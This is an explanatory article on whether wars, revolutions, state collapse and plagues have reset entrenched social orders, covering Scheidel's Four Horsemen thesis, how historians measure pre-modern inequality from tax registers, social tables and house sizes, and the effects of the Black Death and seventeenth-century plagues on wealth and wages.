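# Wars, revolutions, plagues and collapses as resets of entrenched social orders

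## What is a historical reset, and what is the claim about violence?

In most large societies since the spread of farming, a small group has held much of the land and wealth, filled the high offices and passed both on to its children. Such an arrangement of power, property and rank is an entrenched order if the people who benefit from it can normally block attempts to change it. A reset is a break that removes an entrenched order's ruling elite, its property system or much of its inequality within about a generation. Historians mostly look for resets in wars, revolutions, epidemics and the collapse of states. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel makes the best-known general claim about these events, that over thousands of years only violent shocks have reduced inequality by much.

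### What a shock can change

A shock can change who is on top, the rules of property, or how unequal the society is. These changes often don't happen together.

Elite turnover, the replacement of the people at the top, was common in traditional wars of conquest. In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* (2017), an extract from the book's introduction, Scheidel writes that wars of conquest and plunder were likely to enrich the winning side's elite and impoverish the losing side. A peasant in the conquered country might have a new landlord but pay the same rent. The old ruling families would have lost everything, but the gap in wealth between landlord and peasant would be unchanged.

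Leveling is a fall in the inequality of income or wealth, whether the poor gain or the rich lose. It can happen while the elite and the property rules stay in place, as it did after the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in the fourteenth century. Scheidel writes in *The only conquerors of inequality are the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse* (2017), a column for the American broadcaster PBS, that the plague killed at least a third of Europeans and about half the people in places like England. Landowners kept their land, but there were fewer tenants to rent it and fewer laborers to work it, so rents fell, and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by about 150 percent in places like England.

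The property regime is the set of rules that say who may own, inherit, sell and work land, capital or people. Communist governments in Russia and China changed it outright. They took the property of the rich, often killing the owners, nationalized land and industry, and set wages and prices themselves. All three changes came at once in these cases, which is perhaps why most people picture a reset as a revolution. But property rules can also change alone. Suppose a king has always granted estates for life, and a new law lets the holders leave them to their children. The same families still have the same land, and no measure of inequality changes, but their hold on the land is much firmer and a later king will find it harder to weaken.

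So a conquest that replaces one landed class with another can be a reset even if no poor household benefits, and a plague can be a reset even if every lord keeps his manor. Scheidel's thesis is only about leveling.

### Measuring inequality

In *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, a review of Scheidel's book, Hoyer (2018) notes that Scheidel relies mainly on two measures of inequality, top shares and the Gini coefficient. A top share is the portion of all income or wealth that goes to the richest 1 or 10 percent. The Gini coefficient summarizes the whole distribution in one number, from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

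To calculate a Gini coefficient for wealth, take every possible pair of households, write down the gap between the two, and add up the gaps. Then divide by the number of households times their total wealth:

Gini = (sum of the gaps between all pairs) ÷ (number of households × total wealth)

Take five households that own 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 units, 20 in all. They form ten pairs, and the gaps add up to 50. Five households times 20 units is 100, so the Gini is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. The richest household, which is the top 20 percent of this tiny society, has a top share of 12 ÷ 20, or 60 percent. (With only five households the Gini cannot get past 0.8, even if one of them owns everything. The ceiling approaches 1 as the number of households grows.)

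Several things might then happen to these households:

| Event | Holdings afterwards | Total | Gini | Share of the richest household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 2, 4, 12 | 20 | 0.50 | 60% |
| The richest loses 8 units and nobody gains | 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 | 12 | 0.30 | 33% |
| The richest gives 2 units to each of the others | 3, 3, 4, 6, 4 | 20 | 0.14 | 30% |
| The richest and one of the poorest swap places | 12, 1, 2, 4, 1 | 20 | 0.50 | 60% |
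| Every household loses half | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 6 | 10 | 0.50 | 60% |

A fire that burns two-thirds of the richest household's wealth lowers the Gini from 0.5 to 0.3, a large leveling, but leaves the other four households as poor as before. Sharing out the same 8 units lowers the Gini further and doubles or triples what the poorest three own. A historian who knows only that the Gini fell cannot tell which of these happened. The swap is elite turnover and changes neither measure. The even loss takes the same fraction from everyone, so it does not level at all. A disaster levels only if the rich lose a larger fraction of their wealth than the poor do.

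The Gini can also change when the top share does not. If the household with 4 units gives one unit to each of the two poorest, the holdings become 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. The Gini falls to 0.4, but the top share stays at 60 percent because it does not depend on how the rest is divided. The advantage of a top share is that it is easy to understand. In Britain before the First World War, the richest 10 percent held more than 90 percent of all private wealth, according to Quartz's *How to reduce inequality*, an interview with Scheidel. By the time of the interview, their share was a little more than half.

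### Scheidel's thesis

Other scholars had already linked the relative equality of the mid-twentieth century to the world wars, including the French economist Thomas Piketty in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which covers about 200 years. Scheidel, who specializes in ancient Rome, wanted to know whether the same link held throughout history, according to a January 2017 Stanford article about his book. The book is a synthesis based mostly on other historians' published work.

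According to Scheidel, inequality in stable societies tends to rise, or to stay high once it has risen. He finds this pattern in Pharaonic Egypt, the Roman Empire, Victorian England and the United States. He argues that every major fall in inequality in the historical record resulted from one or more of four kinds of violent shock, which he calls the Four Horsemen: mass-mobilization war, transformative revolution, state failure and lethal pandemics.

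For most of history, inequality fell mainly through state failure and disease. The rich of an early state usually held power themselves or had connections to those who did, and the state protected their property. When the state collapsed, they lost their offices, connections and protection. Poor people suffered too, often terribly, but they had less to lose, so the gap narrowed. Scheidel traces this pattern from the end of Old Kingdom Egypt and of the Akkadian empire in Mesopotamia, some 4,000 years ago, to Somalia in the late twentieth century. Pandemics such as the Black Death killed workers but left land and buildings intact, which made labor more expensive and land cheaper. Elites commonly tried to freeze wages and obligations by decree and by force, but often failed.

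War and revolution became the main causes of resets in the twentieth century. Scheidel counts only wars and revolutions that meet strict criteria, which summaries of his book tend to omit.

To reduce inequality, a war must reach into the whole of society and mobilize people and resources on a scale that was often feasible only for modern nation-states. Most wars have not done this, but the two world wars did. About a tenth of the American population served in the armed forces during the Second World War. Governments taxed the rich at extreme rates, controlled prices and production, and printed money, which lost value and eroded savings. Bombing and the breakdown of trade destroyed or devalued capital, while full employment raised the pay of unskilled workers. The wars also helped expand voting rights, trade unions and the welfare state, partly because governments had to offer something in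 return for so much sacrifice. Scheidel places most of the resulting "Great Compression" of incomes and wealth between 1914 and 1945, though it generally continued for several more decades. He judges the effects of the Napoleonic wars and the American Civil War to have been mixed, and finds no systematic effect in most other wars.

Most uprisings don't qualify either. Peasant revolts and urban risings were common before modern times but usually failed, and civil wars in developing countries tend to make incomes more unequal. A revolution qualifies if it is intense enough to change who has access to land, capital and income across a whole society. The communist revolutions did this by seizing property, redistributing it and, often, merging private farms into collective ones. The French Revolution was far less bloody and, in Scheidel's reading, reduced inequality correspondingly less. Scheidel's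 explanation for the timing of the most leveling revolutions is that only the twentieth century had "revolutionaries who wielded both machine guns and radical programs" (quoted in Payne's 2019 review in the *Journal of World-Systems Research*).

Scheidel's thesis, as Payne puts it, is that almost all equalizations come from violent shocks, though not all such shocks lead to equalization. A war that made the rich richer is therefore consistent with the thesis, and Scheidel himself discusses several. A counterexample would be a large leveling in a society that no such shock had affected, directly or indirectly, and critics have proposed candidates.

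Scheidel uses "indirectly" broadly. He holds that the world wars and the fear of communism changed policy even in countries that did not fight. Sweden was neutral in the Second World War, but it mobilized its population, taxed heavily and intervened in its economy much as the combatants did, so he counts its leveling as an effect of the war. His claim is also limited to large reductions in inequality. He grants that inequality has sometimes fallen in peace, and names Latin America in the early 2000s as the most promising case, but calls that decline modest and doubts that it will last. In his view, land reform has tended to work best where violence or the threat of it stood behind it, economic crises have had only short-lived effects, and democracy does not reduce inequality by itself. In the introduction he says that every single major compression came from the four shocks, but the closing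 lines that Hoyer quotes allow for "the rarest of exceptions." His argument concerns only inequality within countries. Payne points out that it leaves aside the gap between rich countries and poor ones, which colonial conquest, for example, could widen while an epidemic narrowed differences among the conquered.

Scheidel's final claim is that the effects wear off. New states replace those that failed, populations grow back, and wartime taxes come down. After the plague subsided in Europe around 1500, population growth pushed wages down and rents up again. About a century later, Scheidel says, inequality was back to where it had been before the Black Death. In his account, a reset is normally followed by re-entrenchment, in which old or new elites regain a secure hold.

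"I am not advocating war," Scheidel told Stanford. *The Great Leveller* (Green, 2017), an account of a conversation with him, cites his book's view that nobody in their right mind would want the horsemen to ride again. Scheidel thinks they are unlikely to return, which he considers good news but also a problem for would-be reformers. He complains that people who propose ways to reduce inequality tend to copy the policies of the 1940s and 1950s without asking whether governments could have adopted them in calmer times.

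### Path dependence and lock-in

If inequality always returned to its old level and nothing else had changed, a reset would matter only to the people who lived through it. Whether it matters for longer depends on path dependence, which means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Imagine two kingdoms that lose the same share of their peasants to the same plague. One frees its serfs to attract labor, the other ties them more tightly to the land, and three centuries later the two still have different laws and different ruling classes. The choice made after the plague would have mattered even if wages had followed similar curves in both kingdoms.

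Lock-in is a stronger idea than entrenchment. It is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes for some feature of society remain likely. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on how artificial intelligence could stabilize institutions, gives human extinction as an example, because it would end all uncertainty about humanity's future. *What is lock in* gives several definitions, including a narrower one that requires a particular property of the world to be very likely to hold for a very long time. An order can be entrenched without being locked in under either definition. The Roman ruling class, for example, was rich and secure for centuries, but in the west it lost its wealth when the empire collapsed.

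People who think about advanced AI care about this history because such AI might let an entrenched order withstand the shocks that broke earlier ones. Advanced AI here means AI that can do nearly all work, including policing, soldiering and administration, at least as well and as cheaply as people. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill lists AI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power among the developments that could have extremely persistent effects. If they do, it would matter a great deal which order was in place when they arrived.

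## How is inequality measured in societies without income statistics?

Regular surveys of household income are modern, so historians calculate inequality in earlier societies from documents written for other purposes, mostly taxation, and archaeologists calculate it from the remains of houses. Some of these sources measure wealth and others income. Wealth is usually the more unequal of the two, so a Gini coefficient from a tax register can't be compared directly with one from a list of incomes. Following one kind of source over time is a safer way to see whether inequality rose or fell.

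### Property tax registers

The best evidence for medieval and early modern Europe comes from property tax registers, which Italians called *estimi*. Local officials listed and valued each household's taxable land and buildings, and sometimes its trading capital. Historians add up each household's property and calculate the Gini coefficient from the totals. In *Economic inequality in preindustrial Europe, 1300-1800*, the economic historian Guido Alfani explains that officials estimated how much tax a property could bear, not its market price. He argues that the values must have stayed roughly proportional to market prices, since taxpayers would otherwise have protested.

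Alfani estimates inequality for a whole region by turning each town or village into 100 imaginary households that reproduce its distribution of wealth, then weighting them by the region's urban and rural populations. This sometimes requires a bold assumption. For Piedmont, in northwestern Italy, he had to assume that the gap in average wealth between town and country was always the same as in one district in the seventeenth century.

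The main weakness of the registers is that they usually omit the old estates of the Church, feudal land, and households with nothing to tax. Alfani and Ammannati (2017) point out in *Long-term trends in economic inequality* that registers for the villages around Florence also omit land owned by Florentine citizens. If a Florentine merchant bought half the farms in a village, those farms would disappear from its register.

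The effect of leaving out the propertyless is easy to calculate. If they make up a share *p* of all households, and the Gini among the owners is *G*, then

Gini of all households = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *G*

Around 1450, about a third of the taxpayers in eleven communities near Florence had no taxable wealth. The Gini was 0.50 without them and 0.66 with them. Elsewhere in Italy, according to Alfani, the propertyless were usually only 3 to 7 percent of households, so leaving them out distorted the Gini only slightly. A constant distortion would do little harm to a comparison over time, but a change in the propertyless share can hide a change in inequality. Suppose a war ruins many smallholders and the propertyless go from 10 to 30 percent of households, while the Gini among the remaining owners stays at 0.5. The Gini for all households rises from 0.55 to 0.65, but the Gini calculated from registers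 that omit the propertyless stays the same.

Researchers often put a bootstrap confidence interval around a Gini coefficient. They draw households at random from their data, putting each back before drawing the next, until they have a new sample of the same size. They calculate its Gini, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains, say, the middle 80 percent of the results. The range shows how far the Gini might be off because of which households happened to be in the sample, which is useful for a small village or a damaged register. But it doesn't account for households that officials never listed, since every draw comes from the list, so the interval can be narrow and the Gini still wrong if a register omits all the poor.

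Calculating a single inequality figure can take a lot of work, as it did for Siena. Between 1316 and 1320 the city's government valued the land and buildings of everyone in the city and its territory. Cristoferi (2025), in *Economic inequality in early fourteenth-century Siena and in its countryside*, had to check or correct nearly a fifth of the entries in the database for the city, because totals were missing or two taxpayers had the same name. The Gini among private owners was 0.788. Cristoferi then added one propertyless household for every four owners, which raised it to 0.830. He also cites an estimate of one for every two owners, which by the formula above would give about 0.86. Eight of the city's 59 registers are lost, including the one that listed a hospital with some of the largest landholdings in the state, and bootstrapping cannot recover the missing records.

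### Social tables

A social table lists a society's classes, with the number of people in each and their average income. The best-known example is Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688, which has 31 classes, from lords down to paupers and vagrants. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) uses such tables for 18 of its 28 societies, and occupational censuses, tax records and similar sources for the rest.

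The simplest way to calculate a Gini from a social table is to assume everyone in a class earns the class average. This ignores inequality within classes, so it gives a lower bound. Milanovic and colleagues calculated a second figure that allows for as much inequality within each class as possible, provided that nobody in a lower class earns more than anyone in a higher one. The two figures are usually very close. For England in 1688 they are 0.449 and 0.450.

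That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both figures are calculated as if incomes in different classes never overlapped. A prosperous farmer could easily earn more than a poor gentleman. The problem is worst when a table has only a few broad classes. The table for China in 1880 has three, and its Gini of 0.245 is the lowest of the 28. Milanovic and colleagues reply that observers who saw a finely graded society would have listed more classes, which is plausible but hard to check.

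A social table also depends on what its compiler knew. King at least lived in the society he described, whereas two modern scholars, one of them Scheidel, reconstructed the table for the Roman Empire in AD 14.

### The inequality possibility frontier

A poor society can be only so unequal, because the poor must receive at least enough to live on and the elite can take only what is left. Milanovic and colleagues call the highest Gini possible at each level of average income the inequality possibility frontier.

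Their example is a society of 100 people who each need 10 units of income to survive. Ninety-nine are peasants who get exactly 10 each, and one is a lord who takes the rest. If total income is 2,000, the peasants receive 990 and the lord 1,010. The gap between the lord and each peasant is 1,000, so the gaps add up to 99,000. Dividing by the number of people times total income (100 × 2,000) gives a Gini of 0.495. The same calculation for lower incomes gives:

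| Total income | Each peasant's income | The lord's income | Maximum Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 0.495 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 510 | 0.33 |
| 1,050 | 10 | 60 | 0.047 |

When the elite is a tiny part of a large population, the maximum is very nearly

Maximum Gini = (average income − subsistence) ÷ average income

Suppose a drought or an invasion cuts this society's total income from 2,000 to 1,500. The Gini falls by a third. This counts as leveling, but no peasant has gained any income, and the lord still takes everything above subsistence. So when a disaster impoverishes a whole society, a fall in the Gini may mean only that the elite had less surplus to take.

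To separate the two, Milanovic and colleagues divide the actual Gini by the maximum and call the result the inequality extraction ratio. In the example, it stays at 100 percent. If the Gini had instead stayed at 0.30 as income fell, the ratio would have risen from about 60 to about 90 percent. The average Gini of the 28 pre-industrial societies was 0.457, not far above the 0.411 of the countries that now occupy roughly the same territory. But inequality in the older societies was about 77 percent of the maximum possible, compared with only 44 percent in the modern ones.

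The ratio is sensitive to the assumed subsistence income. Milanovic and colleagues use 300 dollars a year at 1990 prices. In a society with an average income of 600 dollars, the maximum Gini is then 0.5. With the 400 dollars that the economic historian Angus Maddison assumed, it would be 0.33. Even with the lower figure, Mughal India in 1750 has a ratio of 113 percent, which should be impossible. The income estimate may be wrong, or some people may have temporarily lived on less than they needed to survive.

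The frontier also limits inequality of income but not of wealth, since a laborer can live on wages and own nothing. It can't explain a fall in inequality after an epidemic that left the survivors better off, because the maximum Gini rises with average income.

### Rents and wages

Where no register or social table exists, historians may still have an estate's account books, which record land rents and laborers' wages. Dividing the rent by the wage gives a rough index of how landowners were doing compared with workers. Suppose an acre rents for 12 pence a year and a laborer earns 2 pence a day. The rent is then worth six days' work. If a plague kills many workers, the rent might fall to 9 pence and the wage rise to 3, making the rent worth three days' work. Inflation cancels out because both amounts are in the same coin. Scheidel's figures for England after the Black Death are of this kind.

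Converting the ratio of rents to wages into a Gini coefficient requires knowing who owned the land and how many people lived on wages. If a few families buy up their neighbors' estates while rents are falling, the ratio goes down even though land ownership becomes more concentrated. Many peasants worked their own plots and seldom earned a wage, and a higher daily wage doesn't mean a higher yearly income if there are fewer days of work. Cristoferi adds in *Socio-economic inequalities during the conjuncture of the fourteenth century* that wage data from before the Black Death are scarce and may not be representative.

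### House sizes

For most of the last 10,000 years there are no documents, so researchers estimate inequality from the sizes of ruined houses, many of which survive. The Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project has gathered measurements of about 53,000 residential buildings from around 4,000 settlements. Its analysis of individual sites, published in *PNAS* in 2025, covers more than 47,000 residential units at more than 1,100 sites. Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman (2025) describe the method in *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality*. For each site and period with at least five measured residences, the researchers calculate a Gini coefficient from the floor areas, including storage space, with an 80 percent bootstrap interval. Houses of the same place and time share a climate, building materials and customs, so differences in size should mostly reflect differences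 between households.

A large house may have belonged to a family with good fields, a family with many members or the holder of a ceremonial office. The project deliberately counts all of these as economic advantages. It treats the result as a minimum for wealth inequality, because a family with ten times the wealth of another rarely has a house ten times as large. Estimates from houses are often close to those from other evidence, where it exists. On the Greek island of Delos, the Gini is 0.54 based on houses and 0.51 based on inscriptions. For the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, the house Gini is 0.75, compared with an income Gini of 0.8 from Spanish colonial documents.

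House sizes can still mislead. Palaces survive better than huts and attract more excavation, though archaeologists may also fail to recognize a palace as a home. A tenant's house is part of the landlord's wealth, not the tenant's. In some regions, the records group together all houses from a long occupation, so a Gini may mix buildings from different centuries. A site can also look equal if the rich lived elsewhere.

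In the project's data, persistent inequality typically appears more than a thousand years after people began to cultivate plants, although many textbooks date its rise to the beginning of agriculture. Kohler and colleagues suggest that early farmers had plenty of land but limited labor, and that some households could get far ahead of others only after population growth made land scarce. In line with this, the project found larger differences in house size where land was the limiting factor. However, house size may be too crude a measure to detect the first differences in rank. In western Asia, unequal burials and rare goods from distant places are possible signs of earlier ones.

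In another of the project's papers, Gary Feinman and colleagues argue that high inequality was not an inevitable result of larger populations or more complex societies. House-size Ginis tend to rise with a state's population and with the number of levels in its settlement hierarchy, but the correlations are weak. Mohenjo Daro in the Indus valley and Teotihuacan in Mexico belonged to large societies with scarce land, yet had low to moderate inequality. Feinman and colleagues point to government as part of the explanation, since Ginis were higher under autocratic rule than where power was shared. However, that difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, so it remains uncertain what kept inequality low in some large societies.

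### Comparing before and after

To show that a shock reduced inequality, a historian needs measurements from before and after it that cover the same kinds of people. For Santa Maria Impruneta, a village near Florence, the historian David Herlihy compared registers from before the Black Death with the Florentine tax survey of 1427 and concluded that wealth had become more concentrated. But the earlier registers left out people too poor to pay tax, while the 1427 survey included almost everybody. When Alfani and Ammannati removed the propertyless from the 1427 figures, the Gini coefficient dropped from 0.66 to 0.54, slightly below the 0.56 of 1330. The 1307 register, however, gives only 0.46, so whether inequality rose or fell depends on which earlier year one chooses.

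The two registers should also be close to the event. Poggibonsi, another Tuscan community, has registers from 1338 and 1357, on either side of the plague of 1348. For Chieri in Piedmont, the nearest usable registers in Alfani's (2014) *Economic inequality in northwestern Italy* are from 1311 and 1437, and much besides the plague happened in those 126 years. The "before" figure for nearby Cherasco comes from a register that officials compiled between 1347 and 1354, while the plague was arriving. Communities usually renewed their registers only every few decades. Alfani knew of only one study with yearly figures, for Ivrea from 1620 to 1674.

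Deaths can change a Gini even if no survivor becomes richer or poorer. In a hypothetical village of 500 households, 200 own 1 unit of land each, 100 own 2, 100 own 4 and 100 own 12, which gives a Gini of 0.50. If an epidemic wipes out 100 of the poorest households and their plots lie abandoned, the Gini falls to 0.46. In Poggibonsi the Gini fell from 0.55 to 0.47, so an effect of this size could account for a good part of such a change. Migration can have the opposite effect: Alfani and Ammannati cite research on Ivrea which found that poor people arriving from the countryside could make a town more unequal even if its total population stayed the same. Ideally a historian would follow the same families from one register to the next, but the surviving documents seldom allow it.

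### Which claims have strong data behind them?

The firmest finding about pre-modern inequality is that it rose. In all eleven rural communities that Alfani and Ammannati studied near Florence, the Gini was higher around 1700 than at any earlier date they measured, and most of the Piedmontese series also rise over the long run. The rise appears in many places with similar registers, and a change in the share of propertyless households is unlikely to explain it, because historians of poverty think that share was growing too.

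The evidence that inequality fell after the Black Death is direct but thin. Cristoferi knows of about fifty serial records from 1250 to 1347, covering somewhat more than thirty places and a few larger regions, and only a few are complete or nearly so. Usable registers from both before and after the plague survive for only a handful of places, mostly in Tuscany, Piedmont, southern France and Catalonia. Claims of leveling elsewhere in Europe depend mainly on rents and wages, which are good evidence that workers gained on landowners but not of how much overall inequality fell.

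Historians mostly infer leveling in the ancient world. They have no tax registers from both before and after the end of Old Kingdom Egypt or the Akkadian empire, and the single Gini coefficient for Rome in AD 14 can't show a fall in inequality. The case for these levelings depends on houses, graves and the argument that the rich had the most to lose. That argument is reasonable, but historians can't use it to determine how much inequality fell or whether the poor ended up with more than before.

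## Did the Black Death and later plagues reduce inequality?

The Black Death reduced inequality in most of the places where historians can measure it, and in some of them the effect lasted about a century. The plagues of the seventeenth century killed a third or more of northern Italy's people but barely reduced inequality there. Both killed workers but left the land intact, so a shortage of labor alone can't explain the difference.

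### What a plague does to wages and rents

In *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, Alfani sets out a simple model of a farming economy in which output depends only on land and labor:

Y = A × R^α × L^β, with α + β = 1

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, R is the amount of land and L is the number of workers. The exponents α and β measure how strongly output responds to land and to labor. If each acre and each worker earns what one more of them would add to output, then

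Rent per acre: r = α × Y ÷ R

Wage per worker: w = β × Y ÷ L

Ratio of rent to wage: r ÷ w = (α ÷ β) × (L ÷ R)

A plague that kills half the workers halves L and leaves R unchanged, so the ratio of rent to wages also halves. Suppose that 100 workers on 100 acres produce 2,000 bushels of grain, and that α is 0.5:

| | Before the plague | After half the workers die |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 2,000 bushels | 1,414 bushels |
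| Wage per worker | 10 bushels | 14.1 bushels |
| Rent per acre | 10 bushels | 7.1 bushels |
| Rent ÷ wage | 1 | 0.5 |

Wages rise by about 41 percent and rents fall by about 29 percent. Output falls by less than half because each survivor has twice as much land to work. With a different α, the ratio of rents to wages would still halve, but wages and rents would change by different amounts. If α were one-third, wages would rise by 26 percent and rents would fall by 37 percent.

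The model assumes that workers are free to leave for a better-paying employer and that employers have no substitute for the workers who died. Machines able to do all the work would be such a substitute.

The ratio also compares the rent from an acre with a worker's wage, so it leaves out how much land each owner holds. Suppose ten families own ten acres each. If all ten survive, each family's rent falls from 100 bushels to 71 while wages rise by 41 percent, so inequality falls. But if five families die out and the other five inherit their land, each surviving family has 20 acres and collects 141 bushels. Its income has also risen by 41 percent, so the ratio of its income to a laborer's is unchanged. The effect of a plague on inequality therefore depends heavily on who inherits.

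### Inheritance and the market in land

When the Black Death arrived, inheritance in most of Europe was partible, meaning that heirs divided an estate among themselves. Mass death therefore broke up large properties quickly. Many people inherited land or houses that they could not look after or did not want. As they sold these, prices fell, and laborers, whose wages had risen, could buy property, some for the first time. Owning land gave them extra income, part of which they could save and invest in more land.

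Property tax registers are useful for testing this part of the story, but they are a poor test of the model because the Gini coefficient doesn't change if every acre loses 29 percent of its value. It falls only if land changes hands or some households disappear from the register.

### How much did wealth inequality fall?

Historians once thought that the Black Death had made wealth more unequal. As Alfani and Murphy recount in *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Pre-Industrial World* (2017), Robert Lopez and Harry Miskimin argued this without data in the 1960s, and David Herlihy's comparison of Tuscan registers seemed to confirm it until later researchers corrected for differences between the registers. The Gini coefficients that Alfani reports for Tuscany and southern France all fell after the plague, and Alfani, Gierok and Schaff (2020), in *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Germany,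 ca. 1300*, add series for German cities:

| Place | Before the plague | First figure after it | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prato | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) | 0.630 (1394), 0.743 (1402) |
| Santa Maria Impruneta | 0.556 (1330) | 0.357 (1350) | Below 0.556 until the 1700s |
| Toulouse | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) | – |
| Albi | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) | – |
| Esslingen | – | 0.755 (1362) | 0.657 (1403), 0.627 (1447) |
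| Munich | – | 0.747 (1369) | 0.659 (1401), 0.605 (1462) |
| Frankfurt | – | 0.766 (1354) | 0.719 (1420), 0.773 (1475) |
| Rostock | – | 0.426 (1378) | 0.566 (1454), 0.640 (1552) |

The two Tuscan falls in inequality are very large. Impruneta's Gini coefficient fell by 0.2 between 1330 and 1350, and a change of that size within a generation is rare. Ongoing research has found steep declines in ten more villages near Florence. In Albi, however, the Gini hardly changed between registers from just before and just after the plague.

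The German series start five years or more after the plague, so they can't show whether it caused a sudden drop in inequality, but they show that inequality fell for decades afterwards in Esslingen and Munich. The two towns' Gini coefficients fell by similar amounts, even though Esslingen's population shrank from about 9,000 to 5,400 between 1350 and 1450 while Munich's grew slightly. Inequality could apparently keep falling in a town that was no longer losing people.

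In Rostock, by contrast, inequality rose from as early as 1378. Rostock was a Hanseatic League trading town on the Baltic coast, where business boomed after the plague. Alfani and colleagues hypothesize that poor migrants came to the town for work and made it more unequal.

The leveling lasted much longer in some places than in others. In Prato, inequality stayed low for about two decades, began to rise in the 1370s and briefly passed its old level in 1402, then settled somewhat below it. In Piedmont, it continued to fall until about 1450. Around the same time, inequality began to rise in most of the German cities, in some abruptly. In Hildesheim, the Gini rose from 0.460 in 1450 to 0.719 in 1504.

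### Wages and incomes

The evidence on income is less direct and less consistent. One set of estimates for England puts the income Gini at 0.33 in 1290 and almost the same in 1381, which would mean no leveling. An older estimate puts the 1290 figure at 0.367, which would mean a modest fall. But poverty clearly declined. According to figures Alfani cites, the share of English households unable to afford a basic respectable standard of living fell from 41 percent in 1290 to 22 percent in 1381. Poverty measured against a fixed standard falls when everyone becomes richer, even if inequality stays the same.

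*Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death* notes that English real wages took several years to increase after the plague and may have dropped at first. They reached their medieval peak only in the late fourteenth century, helped by a steep fall in grain prices after 1375. Alfani and Murphy report early declines in wages in many other places, which they link to laws that held wages down.

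Some historians see the same pattern eight centuries earlier, after Justinian's Plague of 540–41. It was caused by the same bacterium and killed perhaps a quarter to a half of the people around the Mediterranean, including about half of Egypt's. In Egypt, the daily wage of an unskilled city worker, measured in wheat, increased roughly two and a half times between 400 and 720. But that period spans more than three centuries and includes the Arab conquest of Egypt. Alfani considers the plague a possible case of leveling, for which the evidence is very limited.

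### Why labor scarcity didn't always help the poor

In Spain, income inequality seems to have risen for about four decades after 1348, then fallen until about 1430. The evidence is indirect, based on the ratios of rents to wages and of average output to wages. Spain had few people and plenty of land before the plague, so the survivors gained little from having more land per head. The deaths also ended almost a century of growth in towns and trade. Carlos Álvarez Nogal and Leandro Prados de la Escosura, whose research Alfani draws on, estimate that Spanish income per head did not permanently pass its pre-plague level until after 1820.

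Sixteenth-century Mexico is a more serious problem for the model. Smallpox, measles, typhus and other diseases brought by Europeans, together with the violence and disruption of conquest, may have reduced the population by more than 80 percent in some areas. With α at 0.5, losing 80 percent of the workforce should more than double wages. Instead, real wages stagnated throughout the century and began to rise only in the early 1600s, when workers gained some freedom to choose their employers. Scheidel argues that the Spanish forced people to work, building on compulsory labor systems that predated the conquest. Workers who couldn't leave their employers couldn't use the labor shortage to demand higher pay.

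### The plagues of the seventeenth century

Plague returned to northern Italy in 1629 and killed 30 to 35 percent of the population, about two million people. The cities of Piedmont, Lombardy and the Venetian mainland have registers from before and after it, and Alfani compares five of them with Cherasco, a Piedmontese city that escaped the plague. The five did not become more equal relative to Cherasco, as they should have if the plague had leveled wealth. Inequality did not fall in Verona, which lost 62 percent of its people, or in Padua, which lost 59 percent. The Gini fell only in Bergamo, where 38 percent died. It went from 0.723 in 1610 to 0.715 in 1640, but had reached 0.764 by 1700. One unaffected city is a weak basis for comparison, but an effect like the one in Prato would be hard to miss.

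Smaller effects are easy to miss if registers are decades apart. The yearly figures for Ivrea show that inequality fell during the plague and was back to its earlier level by 1632. Alfani thinks such brief dips were probably common, since the death of a third of a population is bound to move some property around.

The most detailed recent study is *Wealth inequality and epidemics in the Republic of Venice (1400–1800)* (Alfani, Di Tullio and Fochesato, 2025). It finds no large or lasting leveling after the plague of 1629–30, although the plague killed 40 percent of the inhabitants of the area studied. It links the long rise in inequality more strongly to regressive taxation, which takes a larger share from the poor than from the rich.

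*The determinants of wealth inequality in the Republic of Venice (1400-1800)* (Alfani, Di Tullio and Fochesato, 2020), a working paper, estimates how inequality varied with taxation, population and urbanization in three cities and 25 rural communities or groups of villages. Venetian taxes favored nobles over commoners and city people over country people. The tax burden per head rose by 16 percent between the mid-sixteenth century and the eve of the plague of 1630, and by another 46 percent between the 1620s and the 1760s and 1770s. After allowing for fixed differences between communities, the three historians found that a 10 percent increase in tax per head was associated with a Gini coefficient about 0.026 higher, while population and urbanization had no clear effect. But the tax figure is the same for every community at a given date, and the registers are at least fifty years apart, so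 there are few dates from which to separate the effect of taxes from that of other changes over the same centuries.

They also found that the plague changed the relationship between a community's population density and its inequality. Before 1630 there was no clear connection, but afterwards denser communities were more unequal. Perhaps the places with the most deaths became both less dense and somewhat more equal. The historians could not test this in the countryside because they had no death figures for individual villages.

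The main exception is Germany, where inequality fell in this period, according to *Economic inequality in preindustrial Germany, ca. 1300–1850* (Alfani, Gierok and Schaff, 2022). In Augsburg the Gini fell from 0.843 in 1604 to 0.751 in 1660. But the plague of 1627–29 coincided with the Thirty Years' War, and historians can't separate their effects.

### How the rich protected their estates

Plague came back repeatedly after 1348, and wealthy families adapted. In Italy heirs still normally divided an inheritance, but more and more of the largest landowners used a legal device, the *fideicommissum*, to pass a fixed set of family properties intact from one generation to the next. Suppose a landowner with 1,200 acres dies and leaves three heirs. If they divide the land, each gets 400 acres, and one who can't find tenants may sell to the neighbors. Under a *fideicommissum* the 1,200 acres stay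 together and none come up for sale, which prevents a buyers' market in land.

This re-entrenchment was unusual because the rich were protecting themselves against the next shock as well as recovering from the last one. The timing fits, and the device would clearly have had this effect on any estate it covered. It is harder to say how much of the difference between the two periods the device explains. Alfani and Murphy offered it as one of several ideas that needed more research.

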